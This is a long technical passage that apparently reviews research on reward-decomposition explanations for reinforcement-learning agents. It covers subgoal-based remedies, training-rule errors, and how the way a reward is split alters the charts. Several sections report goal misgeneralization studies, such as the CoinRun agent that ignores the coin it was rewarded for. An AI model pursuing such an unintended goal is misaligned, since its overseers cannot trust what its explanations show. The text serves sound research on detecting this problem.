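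The second future that Rietz and colleagues describe is also a poor plan, because stepping east and then turning back wastes two moves, each of which loses 16 points in this layout. They write that an optimal policy should have no clear preference for either side, but passing the obstacle once instead of twice is a reason to go right first. A viewer who knew the map and the rules, and trusted the agent to act optimally, could therefore make a reasonable guess from the first chart, but the chart alone would not be enough.

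A detour doesn't explain the change between the charts. If the agent visits the right target and returns through the centre, it will be in exactly the state that the researchers created by editing the flag, so it would take the same route to the left target, with the same detour. Discounting could make that trip count for less from further away, but it wouldn't change the detour.

Estimation error is harder to rule out. Rietz and colleagues found that their second agent's obstacle values kept changing drastically long after the agent had begun to succeed almost every time. If the first agent's values were just as unstable, some of the difference between its two charts could be noise.

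The paper doesn't settle the question. It doesn't report the discount factor or the route the agent took from the centre, and it doesn't compare the obstacle bar with the penalties the agent went on to collect, which would be the most direct test. Rietz and colleagues have published code for training agents in the arena, with an example settings file, so others could make this comparison. The experiment does show that the bars for the same position depend on which targets the agent has left to visit, and that a viewer can't see the planned order in the chart.

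### Showing the subgoal beside the chart

As a remedy, Rietz and colleagues propose building the agent from two controllers, an approach called hierarchical reinforcement learning. An upper controller picks a location in the arena as the subgoal, and a lower controller drives the agent there. The user sees the location along with the lower controller's chart.

The system works as follows:

1. The upper controller chooses one of 121 points on an 11 × 11 grid. Its own reward encourages it to pick points that the lower controller can reach within ten steps, and to pick them so that the agent visits both targets.
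2. The lower controller receives the chosen point as part of its state. Its navigation reward is −10 minus the distance to that point, and its obstacle reward is the same as before.
3. The lower controller learns a separate value for each component, as in drQ. The values now depend on the subgoal as well as on the state and action.
4. The subgoal stays fixed until the lower controller's run ends, and the upper controller then picks another.

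The researchers first trained the lower controller on random subgoals, so that it could reach any of them before the upper controller began to learn.

The experiment compared two situations that differed only in the subgoal. In the first, the obstacle lay between the agent and the subgoal. The RDX showed that South was the best action because it avoided larger obstacle penalties, although it didn't bring the agent closer to the subgoal. In the second, the path was clear and the best action was East. South still had a slight advantage on the obstacle component, but East's advantage in navigation outweighed it.

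The clearest result is for the move East, which takes the agent to the same spot in both situations. Its obstacle value was ten times greater when the obstacle lay between the agent and the subgoal. The immediate obstacle penalty depends only on where the agent ends up, so it is the same in both cases. It also can't be larger than the smaller value, because all later contributions to that value are penalties too. If the values are accurate, at least nine tenths of the larger one therefore comes from penalties the agent expects after this move.

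A viewer who saw the two obstacle bars without the subgoals might conclude that one agent cared ten times as much about collisions. Both bars come from the same agent with the same reward function but different subgoals, so showing the subgoals makes the difference understandable. The chart also adds information, because a subgoal in the west wouldn't by itself explain why the agent drives south.

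### What does the subgoal leave open?

The upper controller's subgoals are at most ten steps away, or 2.5 m of driving. A subgoal to the east shows where the agent will go next, but it may only be a waypoint, and the agent could turn round after reaching it. The three hospital robots would have the same problem if their upper controllers picked nearby locations. All three could display "the fork" when they left the junction, and the cleaner would know no more than before. More distant subgoals would help the cleaner but reveal less about the route.

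A user may also want to know why the agent chose a particular subgoal. The framework of Rietz and colleagues allows the upper controller's reward to be decomposed too, but in the experiment it was not. The user could therefore see which subgoal the controller picked, but not which kinds of reward led to the choice.

Stopping the lower controller's chart at the subgoal also removes information. *A note on goal-based hierarchical RL* (2026) states that values for one segment differ from values for the whole task by an upper-level continuation term, which covers what happens after the subgoal. In the simplified arena with a discount factor of 0.95, an agent that goes right first has an obstacle bar of −2.3 for the whole task. If its current subgoal is ten moves to the east, the obstacle bar for reaching that subgoal is 0. The later penalty is worth −3.8 when valued at the subgoal, and ten steps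 of discounting reduce this to −2.3 at the start. A user who sees the 0 could conclude that the agent will not go near the obstacle, although it has to pass the obstacle twenty moves after reaching the subgoal.

Rietz and colleagues trained a new agent with an explicit subgoal and a different navigation reward; they didn't find the hidden subgoal of their first agent. Their method is therefore useful to someone designing a new robot, but the owner of an ordinary drQ agent can't use it to find out where that agent is going.

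The evidence comes from one simple environment. The researchers designed the hierarchy by hand, and they acknowledge that what a user learns depends on this design. Coordinates are easy to understand in an arena, but another task might need a different kind of subgoal, such as the phrases in human language used by a 2019 method that Saulières describes. The comparison was also qualitative. The researchers interpreted a handful of charts themselves and named a user study as the most important future work.

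Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, propose testing explanations by asking people to pick an agent's next subgoal from a list. They know of no objective way to determine an agent's "true" subgoal, and suggest that researchers may have to label it by hand. An agent with an upper controller avoids this problem because its subgoal is recorded. But if the explanation displays the subgoal, people can just read the answer from it. It would be more useful to ask them what the agent will do after reaching the subgoal, or whether someone should stop the agent now.

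### Explaining a whole grasp instead of a small movement

Lu and colleagues instead made the actions themselves more informative. If a robot arm moves left towards several objects, the movement doesn't show which one it is going to pick up. An action like "grasp the object at this pixel" specifies the object, so the user no longer needs a separate subgoal.

Lu and colleagues' method starts with an image from cameras that record colour and depth. For each reward component, a neural network produces a Q-Map, a grid with one value for every pixel. The value estimates how much of that component the robot will collect if it acts at that pixel. The robot adds the maps and acts at the pixel with the highest total. They trained the maps with the drQ rule.

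An image can contain tens of thousands of pixels, too many for a chart, so the explanation compares the chosen pixel with the best pixel for each individual component. A template turns the differences into sentences. Users can also ask questions of ChatGPT, which receives the values as text.

In the first of two simulated tasks, an arm with a suction gripper picks cubes from a table that also holds bowls. The shape reward is 1 for a cube and 0 for a bowl, and the colour reward rises along the rainbow from 0 for red to 1 for purple. In one scene, the robot chose a blue cube over a purple bowl and a green cube. The RDX showed that the bowl lost on shape and the green cube lost on colour. This explains the robot's priorities well, and the pixel shows which cube it meant to grasp.

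In the second task, a flying agent picks a landing spot from above, with one reward for a flat surface and another for a surface that isn't grey. The agent chose correctly in 90% of its test landings, the same as an ordinary agent trained without splitting the reward. The test was small, with one landing per agent in each of ten runs. In the grasping task, the agent with Q-Maps made the best available choice 90.9% of the time, against 87.6% for the ordinary agent. Splitting the reward seems not to have hurt performance in either task. Lu and colleagues didn't test whether users could identify the agents' goals.

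They claim that their explanations "are not affected by ambiguity issues" because every action comes with a clear goal. This is right about the current grasp, but the training rule also includes the discounted rewards of later grasps in the bars. If the robot is certain to pick up four cubes in a row and the discount factor is 0.5, the shape bar for the first grasp would be 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 1.875. Almost half of that comes from cubes the robot hasn't reached for yet.

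The bar doesn't show which cubes those are. Suppose the robot is about to take a purple cube, and two identical blue cubes remain, one at the far edge of the table and one beside a person's hand. The chart for the purple cube is the same whichever blue cube comes next. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that identical objects create "another ambiguity", which they handle by accepting whichever one the agent picks. For the current grasp, the only open question is why the robot chose that object, but for the next one the person also doesn't know where the arm will go.

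Even the current object's properties can be hard to read from the bars. One example that the researchers give to ChatGPT contains these values:

| Object | Colour | Shape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue cube (chosen) | 0.557 | 0.516 | 1.073 |
| Red cube | 0.017 | 0.745 | 0.762 |

Both objects are cubes, so a successful grasp of either earns a shape reward of 1. No reward in this task is negative, so an accurate shape bar for a grasp that is certain to succeed must be at least 1. A bar of 0.516 would be accurate only if the grasp failed about half the time or more. That is hard to reconcile with the robot's test results, so the network has probably underestimated the value. The ranking was still good enough to pick the better cube, but a user who read the shape bar as a measure of how cube-like an object is would conclude that the red cube was the safer choice.

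The two papers aren't independent evidence that one-step charts mislead people. They share two authors, Magg and Wermter, and Lu and colleagues repeat the earlier paper's claim about the ambiguity without testing it again.

### One value for each intermediate goal

Both remedies show the destination in a label next to the bars. The chart could instead give each place its own bar. If a robot's chart had separate bars for the north and south corridors, the cleaner could see which one the robot was going to use.

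Researchers have long split values by subtask, mostly to help agents learn. In 1999, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* divided the value of a task into values for its subtasks. This let an agent reuse what it had learned about one subtask elsewhere and ignore parts of the state that were irrelevant to that subtask.

A recent version comes very close to a chart of places. Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud (2026), in *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic*, train an agent with an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how good those actions are. During training, a planner supplies a series of intermediate goals on the way to the final one. The agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it reaches each goal, and the critic's total is a sum with one term per goal:

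V(s, all goals) = Σ V(s, g).

The sum is over the goals g in the plan, and every term is calculated on the assumption that the actor is heading for the same final goal. Serris and colleagues cite Juozapaitis and colleagues to justify splitting the value this way, and add a proof for the case in which each goal stops counting once the agent reaches it.

With a discount factor of 0.9, robot A at the hospital junction would have values of 1 for the fork, 0.9 for the north corridor, 0.81 for the north ward, and 0 for the south corridor and south ward. Robot B would have the north and south values swapped, so a reader could tell the two robots apart from the chart. As with any discounted bar, the reader still couldn't tell how much of a value was due to probability and how much to delay.

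Serris and colleagues built the critic for training only. The finished agent runs without the planner, and nobody sees the critic's values. They tested the method on five simulated tasks, including a car in a hallway and a one-legged hopping robot, and measured how often each agent reached its goal. Their method had the best average success across the tasks, although a simpler method that gave the agent extra reward for progress did slightly better with the hopping robot and a two-legged walker.

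Showing those values to users would require changing how the critic learns, because it is trained on the goals in the planner's route and on the agent's current position. If the planner always sends robot A north, the critic may never learn an accurate value for the south corridor. The bar for that corridor could then be wrong, and the cleaner needs both bars to be right. The planners in these experiments were also handcrafted, so the choice of places would again depend on the designer.

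The hopper also shows why a location may not fully describe a subgoal. One of the competing methods trained the agent to take the same action for a distant goal as for one halfway there. The hopper learned to leap towards the goal and then couldn't recover its balance. An agent that only has to reach the halfway point can fall over afterwards, while one that has to continue needs to land upright. Both could display the same location as their subgoal but behave differently on the way to it.

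Other 2025 work on explanation answers different questions. Lee, Sandoval and Cruz (2025), in *Human Decision-Making Concepts with Goal-Oriented Reasoning for Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with different priorities in a simulated movement task, and report that combining reward decomposition with concept tests could distinguish the agents. This would help a user learn an agent's priorities, but not its subgoal. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) comes closer to the cleaner's question, because its method predicts an action's outcome at each future step, including events as well as rewards.

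## Do the numbers describe the agent that is acting?

The hospital robots had exact component values, and those values were for the policy that each robot followed. A trained agent's component values are estimates, and they may be for a policy other than the one that picks its actions.

### Every bar assumes a policy

A component value covers one action and everything the agent does afterwards, so it is always the value of some policy, but the chart doesn't show which one. If a robot goes forward, its collision bar for that action should be short if it then drives carefully and long if it then drives badly, even though the state, the action and the reward function are the same.

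Rietz and colleagues point out that a small obstacle bar is ambiguous. The agent may have learned to avoid the obstacle so well that it expects no penalties, or it may not have learned yet that being near the obstacle is penalized. They add that assuming the agent acts optimally is of limited help, because the user doesn't know the optimal policy's values and so has nothing to compare the bar with.

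The bars for the other actions can sometimes distinguish a robot that has learned to avoid collisions from one that has learned nothing about them. Suppose two robots each have a trolley directly to their left and a collision bar of 0 for going forward. One has learned to steer round trolleys. The other trained in empty corridors, so its collision estimates stayed near their initial value of 0. For turning left, the first robot should have a collision bar near −20, while the second still has a bar of 0. But this works only if a single move makes the collision unavoidable. If the first robot could still brake on its next move, its collision bar would be near 0 for every action, like the second robot's.

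### Why the agent can succeed before its values are right

Rietz and colleagues' second agent was already succeeding almost every time while its values were still changing drastically. The researchers point out that they could have stopped training once the success rate was satisfactory, and might then have got very unexpected charts from a successful agent.

An agent that takes the action with the highest total only needs to rank the actions correctly, which is easier than learning their correct values. At the hospital junction, robot A's bars for going forward were +10 for delivery and −3 for energy, and its total for docking was −1. It would therefore go forward with any collision bar above −8. The correct bar is −2, but a robot with a bar of 0 or −7 would drive to the same ward and succeed just as often. Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) note in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for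 Reinforcement Learning* that two very different value functions can lead to the same policy.

The success rate is also a coarse measure of behaviour. In the arena, success doesn't depend on how close the agent passes to the obstacle, so some of the changes in its values could reflect real changes in its route rather than errors.

Checking the total against the reward that the agent goes on to collect would catch some errors but miss those that cancel out. If the delivery bar is 3 points too high and the collision bar 3 points too low, the total is still right, so each bar needs to be checked separately.

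One simple check is whether each estimate has the right sign. In Lunar Lander, Juozapaitis and colleagues found large positive values for penalties, such as the one for high speed, that can never add to the reward. They traced the error to Adam, the standard procedure that adjusted their networks' weights. Early in training, it could push some estimates slightly above zero. The agent then used these estimates to calculate the targets for later updates, which amplified the error. The researchers doubt that anyone would have noticed without a separate bar for each part of the reward.

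### Three training rules and the policies behind them

The errors above are failures to learn the intended values. A training rule can also be aimed at values that don't describe the finished agent. Juozapaitis and colleagues compared drQ, which updates every component using the action with the highest total, with two alternatives:

- drSARSA updates every component using the action that the agent actually takes next, including the random actions it takes to explore during training.
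- Hybrid Reward Architecture, or HRA, updates each component using the action that is best for that component alone.

The robot that could turn left or right after its current move shows the difference. Its estimates were 8 for delivery and −6 for collision on the left, and 5 and −1 on the right, with γ = 0.9. If it explores by taking a random action 10% of the time, it will turn right 95% of the time and left 5% of the time. The three rules then give these average targets:

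| Rule | Next action assumed | Delivery | Collision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drQ | Right | 4.50 | −0.90 | 3.60 |
| drSARSA | Right 95%, left 5% | 4.64 | −1.13 | 3.51 |
| HRA | Left for delivery, right for collision | 7.20 | −0.90 | 6.30 |

The drSARSA figures are correct for a robot that keeps exploring. But people usually switch exploration off after training, and the bars then include collisions the robot will no longer have. Exploring less during training doesn't solve this. As Juozapaitis and colleagues explain, a chart also needs accurate values for actions the agent would normally reject, and the agent has to try those actions to learn their values.

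HRA's total of 6.30 again doesn't match any action the robot can take. Van Seijen and colleagues designed HRA to learn quickly, not to explain anything. They acknowledge that summing its component values generally doesn't lead to the optimal policy, but the method still scored above human level in the video game Ms. Pac-Man.

"Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning" also tests a version of HRA in which each component's value is calculated as if the agent moved at random. These values do add up correctly, because they all assume the same policy. In a task with five fruits to collect, an agent that took the action with the highest total did better with these values than with HRA's usual ones.

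Such an agent's chart could pass every arithmetic check and still be misleading. For example, an agent might start in the first cell of a three-cell corridor, with a fruit worth 1 in the last cell and γ = 0.9. The agent will walk straight to the fruit in two moves, which is worth 0.9 after discounting. The chart's bar for moving towards the fruit is only 0.71, because it is calculated as if the agent will wander back and forth after the first step.

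### Standing still beside the treasure

Juozapaitis and colleagues tested neural-network versions of all three rules in CliffWorld, the grid with two treasure chests. It also contains gold bars worth 10, and cliffs and a monster that carry penalties. Because the grid is small, they could calculate exact component values. At each stage of training, they did this for the policy the agent would follow without exploring, then measured how far the agent's value bars were from the exact values on average.

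The drQ and drSARSA agents both learned the optimal policy, and their average error fell to nearly zero. drSARSA's design would suggest a larger error. Beside a cliff, an agent that picks randomly among four actions 10% of the time has a 2.5% chance of falling at each step. With a penalty of 10, that adds −0.25 per step to the cliff bar, although the trained agent never falls. The average covers many cells and components, so it could hide errors of this size in the few cells where they matter.

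The HRA agent had large errors and failed at the task. In the cell directly below the full chest, it should have gone up to take the treasure, but it kept going right into the wall until the episode ended. Its treasure bars were similar to the other agents', but it also had a gold bar for each of the three actions that didn't end the episode.

A simplified version shows how this happens. Suppose the treasure is one move away and the gold is four moves away, and that collecting either ends the episode, so the agent can have only one of them. The discount factor is 0.99. HRA learns these values:

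| Action | Treasure | Gold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up, taking the treasure | 15.00 | 0 | 15.00 |
| Right, into the wall | 14.85 | 9.61 | 24.46 |
| One step towards the gold | 14.70 | 9.70 | 24.40 |

If the agent hits the wall, it can still take the treasure on its next move, which is worth 0.99 × 15 = 14.85. It could instead walk to the gold, which is worth 0.99⁴ × 10 = 9.61. Each value is right for an agent that pursues only that reward, but HRA adds them as if one agent could do both. Going up ends the episode, so the gold value of that action is 0.

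Walking towards the gold doesn't have the highest value either. It gains about 0.10 by bringing the gold one step closer, but loses about 0.15 by taking the agent away from the treasure. The agent therefore walks into the wall and stays in the same cell, where the values are the same, so it makes the same choice again. The chart predicts 24.46 points, although no policy could earn more than 15 and this one earns nothing.

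Under drQ, the agent would move up after hitting the wall. Hitting the wall therefore has a gold value of 0 and a total of 14.85, so the agent takes the treasure straight away.

The HRA chart correctly explains the agent's choice. The agent goes right because 24.46 is more than 15, and the difference comes from gold. The chart is wrong only as a forecast. A user who read it as a statement of the agent's goal would expect the agent to head for the gold.

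In one state, the HRA lander, trained with the same rule, left its engines off and crashed. The RDX showed that it did this to avoid penalties for fuel, speed and instability. The training rule was at fault, because the drQ and drSARSA agents landed safely with the same reward function. From the RDX alone, someone could wrongly conclude that the designers had set the penalties too high.

### A correct value with a misleading label

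Even a chart with accurate values for the right policy can mislead if its labels don't match what the network has learned to detect. The robot that predicted a delivery reward wherever it saw a blue sign was invented, but *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) provides a real example. It defines goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

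Researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, beside a wall. When the researchers then placed the coin at random, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

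CoinRun has only one kind of reward, so the agent's value estimate is like a chart with a single bar marked "coin", except that it gives a value for each state rather than each action. Langosco and colleagues compared the estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The values were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers also mapped which parts of the image affected the estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, but they caution that the maps alone don't rule out the coin mattering somewhat.

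In the training levels, a bar that tracks the end of the level is just as accurate as one that tracks the coin. Neither more training on those levels nor a more accurate chart would distinguish them. To tell them apart, one has to move the coin and check whether the bar still tracks it.

Moving the coin during training also helps the agent learn the intended goal. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find them anywhere in a new one. Varying the position helped less in a maze, where Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in a region around the top right corner. The agents kept relying on the location until the region was quite large.

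*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that a few informative levels may not be enough. Suppose the best possible return in any level is 1, and the coin is away from the end in 1% of training levels. An agent that always runs to the end loses nothing in the other 99%, so its average return is at most 0.01 below the best. If training stops once the agent is within 0.02 of the best, it may stop with this agent. The theorem shows that this can happen but not how often it will, so it is compatible with the success of the 2% experiment.

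A check of the bars can fail for the same reason. The 1% of levels in which the label was wrong would barely affect the "coin" bar's average error over the training levels.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. If the agent ignores the coin, those will include levels where the coin has moved. They prove that an ideal version of this method prevents goal misgeneralization. In their experiments, existing versions did better than ordinary training but sometimes still failed. The method also needs training levels where the two goals call for different behavior and the reward is reliable. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if two objectives have the same optimal policies in every training situation, training may produce an agent that is optimal in those situations but pursues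 the unintended objective elsewhere.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the moved coin as its example of the problem, but newer experiments test more than whether it can happen. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, such as a red cross. They then had each agent choose between two objects, using 276 different pairs. To test whether the choices were consistent, Brown and Young scored every object for each agent, based on the agent's choices in three quarters of the pairs. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, the agent more often chose the object with the higher score.

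So the agents had fairly stable preferences, but these didn't match the objects they were trained to find. Shape generally mattered more than colour, so an agent trained to find a red cross might also pursue a black one. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in an earlier maze, where an agent trained to find a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. A user therefore can't assume that a bar marked "red cross" tracks redness, or that it tracks crosses.

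The chart may omit some of what influences the agent's choices. Most of Brown and Young's agents trained on one object and then on another, and they kept their preferences for features of the first. A chart based on the second reward function would have no bar for the first object, even though it still influenced what the agent did. Brown and Young measured only the agents' choices, so we don't know how such preferences would affect the bars.

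Some policies can be inspected directly instead. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains agents whose policy is a decision tree, a series of simple tests that a person can read. One agent trained in a grid where the goal and a patch of lava never moved. Its tree showed that it had learned to solve only that layout, and running it in other layouts confirmed this. The thesis calls this goal misgeneralization, but the agent got stuck when the layout changed, which Langosco and colleagues would probably class as a loss of skill. Policies that are large neural networks are much harder to read.

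### When a separate network picks the action

A drQ agent adds up the values shown as bars for each action and takes the action with the highest total. Those values determine what it does, even if they are wrong or their labels are misleading. Many modern agents are actor-critic agents, in which the actor chooses the action and the critic only estimates values. The two can be separate networks or share most of a network and split near the end. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the critic to a measuring instrument. During training, the actor becomes more likely to repeat actions that turned out better than the critic estimated. After training, the actor can run without the critic.

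One can split a critic's value into components, as Serris and colleagues did with intermediate goals, and chart the components. But the chart would show the critic's estimates, and the actor's behavior might not match them.

Langosco and colleagues found such a difference in their actor-critic CoinRun agent. They changed the end wall so that the agent could walk through it. The critic's value was highest just before the wall, where the coin had been during training. An actor that sought high values should have stopped there or come back. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and passed through.

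The designers had rewarded the coin, the critic's values tracked the wall, and the actor had learned to move right. In the training levels, all three led to the same behaviour. The actor and critic came to disagree even though they shared most of their network. But the space beyond the wall was unlike anything in training, so this experiment can't show how often an actor and critic would disagree in more familiar situations.

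*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) gives a reason to expect the actor and critic to differ. In its example, an agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The actor only needs to know whether the current part is good, but the critic also needs to know how many parts are left to predict the total reward. In experiments on a set of video games that includes CoinRun, a separate critic network held 35% more information about which training level the agent was in than a network shared by the actor and critic, while a separate actor network held 20% less. A bar could therefore reflect details that don't affect the agent's choice. Both separate networks held more information about future reward than the shared one, so the separation wasn't complete.

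A critic can also be wrong about every environment while the actor always picks the best action. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that train in several environments at once with a single critic that can't tell the environments apart. In one example, the best action gives a reward of 1 in an easy environment and 0.4 in a hard one, and the agent meets both equally often. If the actor always picks the best action, the critic's correct average is 0.7, which is 0.3 too low in the easy environment and 0.3 too high in the hard one. Liu and colleagues prove that the actor still converges to the best action, so its final behaviour need not reflect the critic's errors.

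They do slow learning down. Telling the critic which environment it was in raised the average score on new levels of 16 video games by 40.8%. The same information would also make a chart more accurate in the training environments. But the critic identifies each environment by an arbitrary number, and a building the robot has never seen hasn't been assigned one.

The values can also be wrong when the actor and critic agree. *Behavioral Cloning Outperforms Entropy-Regularized RL* describes an agent for simulated tumour treatment that learned to copy a successful teacher and then trained further with an actor-critic method.

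The further training made the agent worse. It settled on a low dose that controlled the tumour without curing it. *Behavioral Cloning Outperforms Entropy-Regularized RL* (2026) reports that the critic assigned a higher value to the agent's own dose than to the teacher's in 96% of the states along the teacher's successful treatment. A chart drawn from this critic would have favoured the worse treatment in almost every one of them.

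The paper treats this as an error in the critic, and it may well be one. But a critic normally estimates the value of taking an action once and then returning to the agent's own policy. One dose from the teacher followed by the agent's usual low doses might really have little value, even though the teacher's full treatment cures the patient. So we can't tell from the comparison whether the critic is wrong or is correctly estimating the value of following a bad policy.

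Language models that act as agents show the opposite gap, choosing poor actions even when their internal activity encodes good estimates of each action's value. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested three models on finding a route through a small grid and buying products in a simulated web shop. They trained a probe, a simple formula that reads a quantity from a network's internal activity, to rank the available actions. In the grid, the probe ranked the best action first while the model chose a worse one in 34.2% to 58.3% of states, depending on the model. The reverse happened in less than 2%. In the shop, the probe was right and the model wrong in about 40% to 44% of the states tested.

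These were not reward charts, and the researchers had trained the probe on correct answers. The probe shows that the information was present, but not that the model used it to choose. When Luo and colleagues altered the model's internal activity in the direction that the probe read as higher value, the effect on its choices was small and inconsistent. Altering the activity to match how it naturally changes when the values change affected the choices more reliably.

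The grid values were also calculated for a policy that the models didn't follow, in which the agent takes the shortest known route after its next move. The smallest model instead got stuck alternating between two actions in 81.2% of its runs.

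## How much does the chart depend on how the reward was divided?

The chart depends on which points someone decides to count under which name, even when the values are exact and computed for the right policy. The same robot with the same total reward can therefore have many charts.

At the hospital junction, robot A's bars for going forward were +10 for delivery, −3 for energy and −2 for collision. A manager who sees driving to the ward as part of delivering might count the cost of each move under "delivery". The chart then has two components:

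| Component | Forward | Dock | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery, including moves | +7 | −1 | +8 |
| Collision | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Total (Q-value) | 5 | −1 | +6 |

Robot A receives the same total reward after every move, so it has no reason to behave differently. But the chart now shows a delivery bar of −1 for docking, although the robot delivers nothing when it docks.

### Moving points between components

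The manager's change is one case of a general rule. Take any amount X, which may depend on the state, the action and the next state. Add it to the reward of one component and subtract it from the reward of another. If Q_X(s, a) is the expected discounted sum of X after the agent takes action a in state s, the two component values become

Q₁′(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q_X(s, a)

Q₂′(s, a) = Q₂(s, a) − Q_X(s, a).

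The total stays the same. In the manager's chart, X is −1 for every move, so Q_X is −3 for going forward and −1 for docking.

The transfer doesn't affect learning either, if the agent uses drQ and stores its values in a table. drQ chooses actions by their totals, and the division doesn't change how the totals are updated. Two such agents that start with the same totals and get the same random draws will make the same choices throughout training. The division does affect learning under HRA, because HRA gives each component its own best action. Merging treasure and gold into one component would have fixed the agent that stood beside the treasure, because it would have learned that it could have only one of them.

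The effect of dividing the reward is less predictable with neural networks. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) modified a common actor-critic method to learn one value per reward component. The modified method performed about as well as the original in most environments, but significantly worse with a simulated walking robot called Ant. They traced the problem to bad predictions about the rare episodes that ended early. The original method may have been less affected because the reward for moving forward and the penalty for movement partly cancel in the total. A training procedure that balances the components' errors recovered most of the lost performance.

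The mathematics works even if X is not sensible. Suppose that whenever robot A docks, the designers add 12 points under "delivery" and subtract 12 under "energy". Its delivery bars are then 10 for going forward and 12 for docking, and its energy bars are −3 and −13. The totals are still 5 and −1, but the RDX is now −2 for delivery, +10 for energy and −2 for collision, so the robot appears to go forward to save energy.

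Those labels are unreasonable, and a rule that "delivery" may contain only points connected with deliveries would exclude them. But the rule wouldn't settle whether the points lost on the drive to the ward belong under "delivery". An accountant who splits a building's rent between departments faces a similar choice.

### Shaping rewards that move every bar equally

Some changes move the bars without affecting the RDX. The best-known come from research on shaping rewards like the hints in Lunar Lander.

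Careless hints can change what an agent does. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and gets a bonus of 3 for each move towards its goal. It gains 2 points for moving forward and loses 1 for moving back, so it scores more by riding in circles than by arriving. In a similar case from a 1998 experiment, a simulated bicycle circled its starting point.

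In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a kind of hint that avoids this problem. The designers give every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pay the agent

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from s to s′. The bicycle would then lose 3 points for each move back, which cancels the bonus for moving forward. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, states their main result: under standard conditions, any policy that is optimal with these hints is also optimal without them.

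To see what the hints do to a chart, suppose the designers add F to the delivery component. The agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and the episode ends in s_T. The hints add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the ends remain. If the potential is 0 when the episode ends, the sum is −Φ(s₀), and s₀ is the state the agent is in now. The new delivery value is therefore

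Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

for every action a. Klassen notes that the equation holds for any policy, not only the optimal one.

For robot A, let the potential be 4 at the junction, 6 at the fork, 8 in the north corridor and 0 once the robot delivers or docks. Going forward earns hints of +2, +2 and −8, a total of −4. Docking earns a single hint of 0 − 4 = −4. The delivery bar falls from +10 to +6 for going forward and from 0 to −4 for docking, so the difference is still 10. A user who saw only the −4 might think the hospital penalizes the robot for docking without delivering.

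The total also falls by 4 for both actions, so the robot still goes forward. The designers could restore the total by subtracting the same hints from the energy component. The energy bars would then be +1 for going forward and +3 for docking. These positive bars would be correct, although they look like mistakes because moving only ever uses energy.

Wiewiora proved that an agent can get the same benefit without hints if its Q-values start higher by Φ(s). If it has the same experiences as an agent with hints, the two agents' Q-values always differ by exactly Φ(s). The usual ways of choosing actions depend only on the differences between the Q-values of actions in the same state, so both agents behave identically, and nobody could tell from their behaviour which one had the longer bars.

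### Which changes leave the differences alone?

A transfer of points leaves the RDX unchanged in every state only if it has this potential form on average. The proof takes three steps:

1. If the RDX doesn't change, Q_X(s, a) must be the same for every action in s. Call this common value −Φ(s).
2. Q_X(s, a) is also the expected value of X on the current move plus γ times the expected value of −Φ(s′), where s′ is the next state.
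3. Setting these equal and rearranging gives E[X] = γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), where E means an average over the possible next states.

All other transfers change the RDX somewhere. The manager's transfer reduced the delivery difference from 10 to 8 because going forward takes three moves and docking takes one.

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that potential shaping is the only addition to the reward that guarantees the same optimal policies across a range of environments. A transfer between components never changes the optimal policy, because it doesn't change the total, but it can still change the chart. The paper also covers potentials that depend on the action. With these, the same cancellation lowers each bar by Φ(s, a), which can differ between actions, so the RDX changes too.

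*Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) treats rewards that differ only by potential shaping as equivalent, so one can choose a version that is easier to understand. This could make raw bars more comparable. The RDX already subtracts out the potential, but neither approach determines whether moves belong under "delivery" or "energy".

### Why a long bar is not a priority

In a simplified game of Pac-Man with a hundred pills left, a pill earns 1 point, a ghost earns 20, and there is no discounting. If the agent turns left, it will catch a ghost but run out of time with ten pills uneaten. If it turns right, it will eat every pill and catch no ghosts.

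| Component | Left | Right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills | 90 | 100 | −10 |
| Ghosts | 20 | 0 | +20 |
| Total | 110 | 100 | +10 |

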